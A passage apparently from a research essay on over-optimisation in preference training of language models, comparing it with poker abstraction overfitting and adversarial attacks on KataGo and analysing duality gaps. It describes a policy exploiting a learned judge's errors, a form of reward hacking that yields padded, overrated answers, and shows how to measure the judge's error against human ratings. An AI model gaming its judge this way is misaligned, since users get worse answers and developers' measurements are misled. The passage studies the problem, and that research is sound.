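Over-optimisation closely resembles the way poker programs overfitted to an abstract game that stood in for the real one. Training kept fixing the programs' weaknesses in the abstract game after this had stopped helping in the real game.

The parallel does not extend to measuring and fixing the problem. Johanson and colleagues still had the real rules of poker, so they could calculate exploitability in the real game and train against an opponent that played it. Developers of language models have no exact formula for human preferences. They can ask people, but only about a small share of the answers that might come up in training or in the search for a best response.

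The pass attack on KataGo worked only under the computer's scoring rules, much as an answer can win only because a learned judge scores it too high. But Go's scoring rules are explicit, so anyone could score the same game under both the computer's rules and the human ones. Nobody can write down the rules people use to choose between answers, and a learned judge can be wrong about any of them.

The cyclic attack captured KataGo's stones, so its wins did not depend on a scoring dispute. Its counterpart in a preference game is an exploiter whose answers still win when people judge them. A tester can distinguish this kind of exploit from one that wins only under the learned payoff by asking people to judge the exploiter's winning answers.

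### The objection that there is no live opponent

A poker player with a weakness loses money when an opponent finds it, but a chatbot usually gives its user one answer that no rival is trying to beat. On this view, even a large duality gap may do no harm.

The objection is strongest for gaps that come from cycles. In the example with A, B and C, the best response to always answering A is always answering C, but switching to it would double the gap. Mixing the answers would remove the gap, but a user who sees only one answer may not benefit.

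Other gaps mean users are missing something better. If people prefer one answer to every alternative at least 90% of the time, a policy that never gives it has a human gap of at least 0.8. Most users would be better off with that answer, even if no rival offers it. A tester can help distinguish the two cases by measuring the exploiter's own gap. If the exploiter beats π and is hard to beat, it is probably an improvement.

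Users also choose among rival models, and developers can train their models to win such comparisons. This makes the human gap commercially important, but a rival is unlikely to be a full best response. People also care about price and speed, and they usually choose one model for many tasks rather than the best one for each prompt. A developer worried only about current competitors can compare the models directly.

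The objection is weakest when applied to training. Every update rewards the policy for answers the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. The policy therefore acts as an adversary to the judge, even if nobody intends this. Users then receive the overrated answers, such as the padded ones in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can also use this to measure the judge's error. If a trained policy beats the reference policy 95% of the time according to the judge but only 70% according to people, the judge is wrong about this pair by 25 percentage points. ε is therefore at least 0.25, and the bound on the difference between the reference policy's learned and human gaps is at least 0.5.
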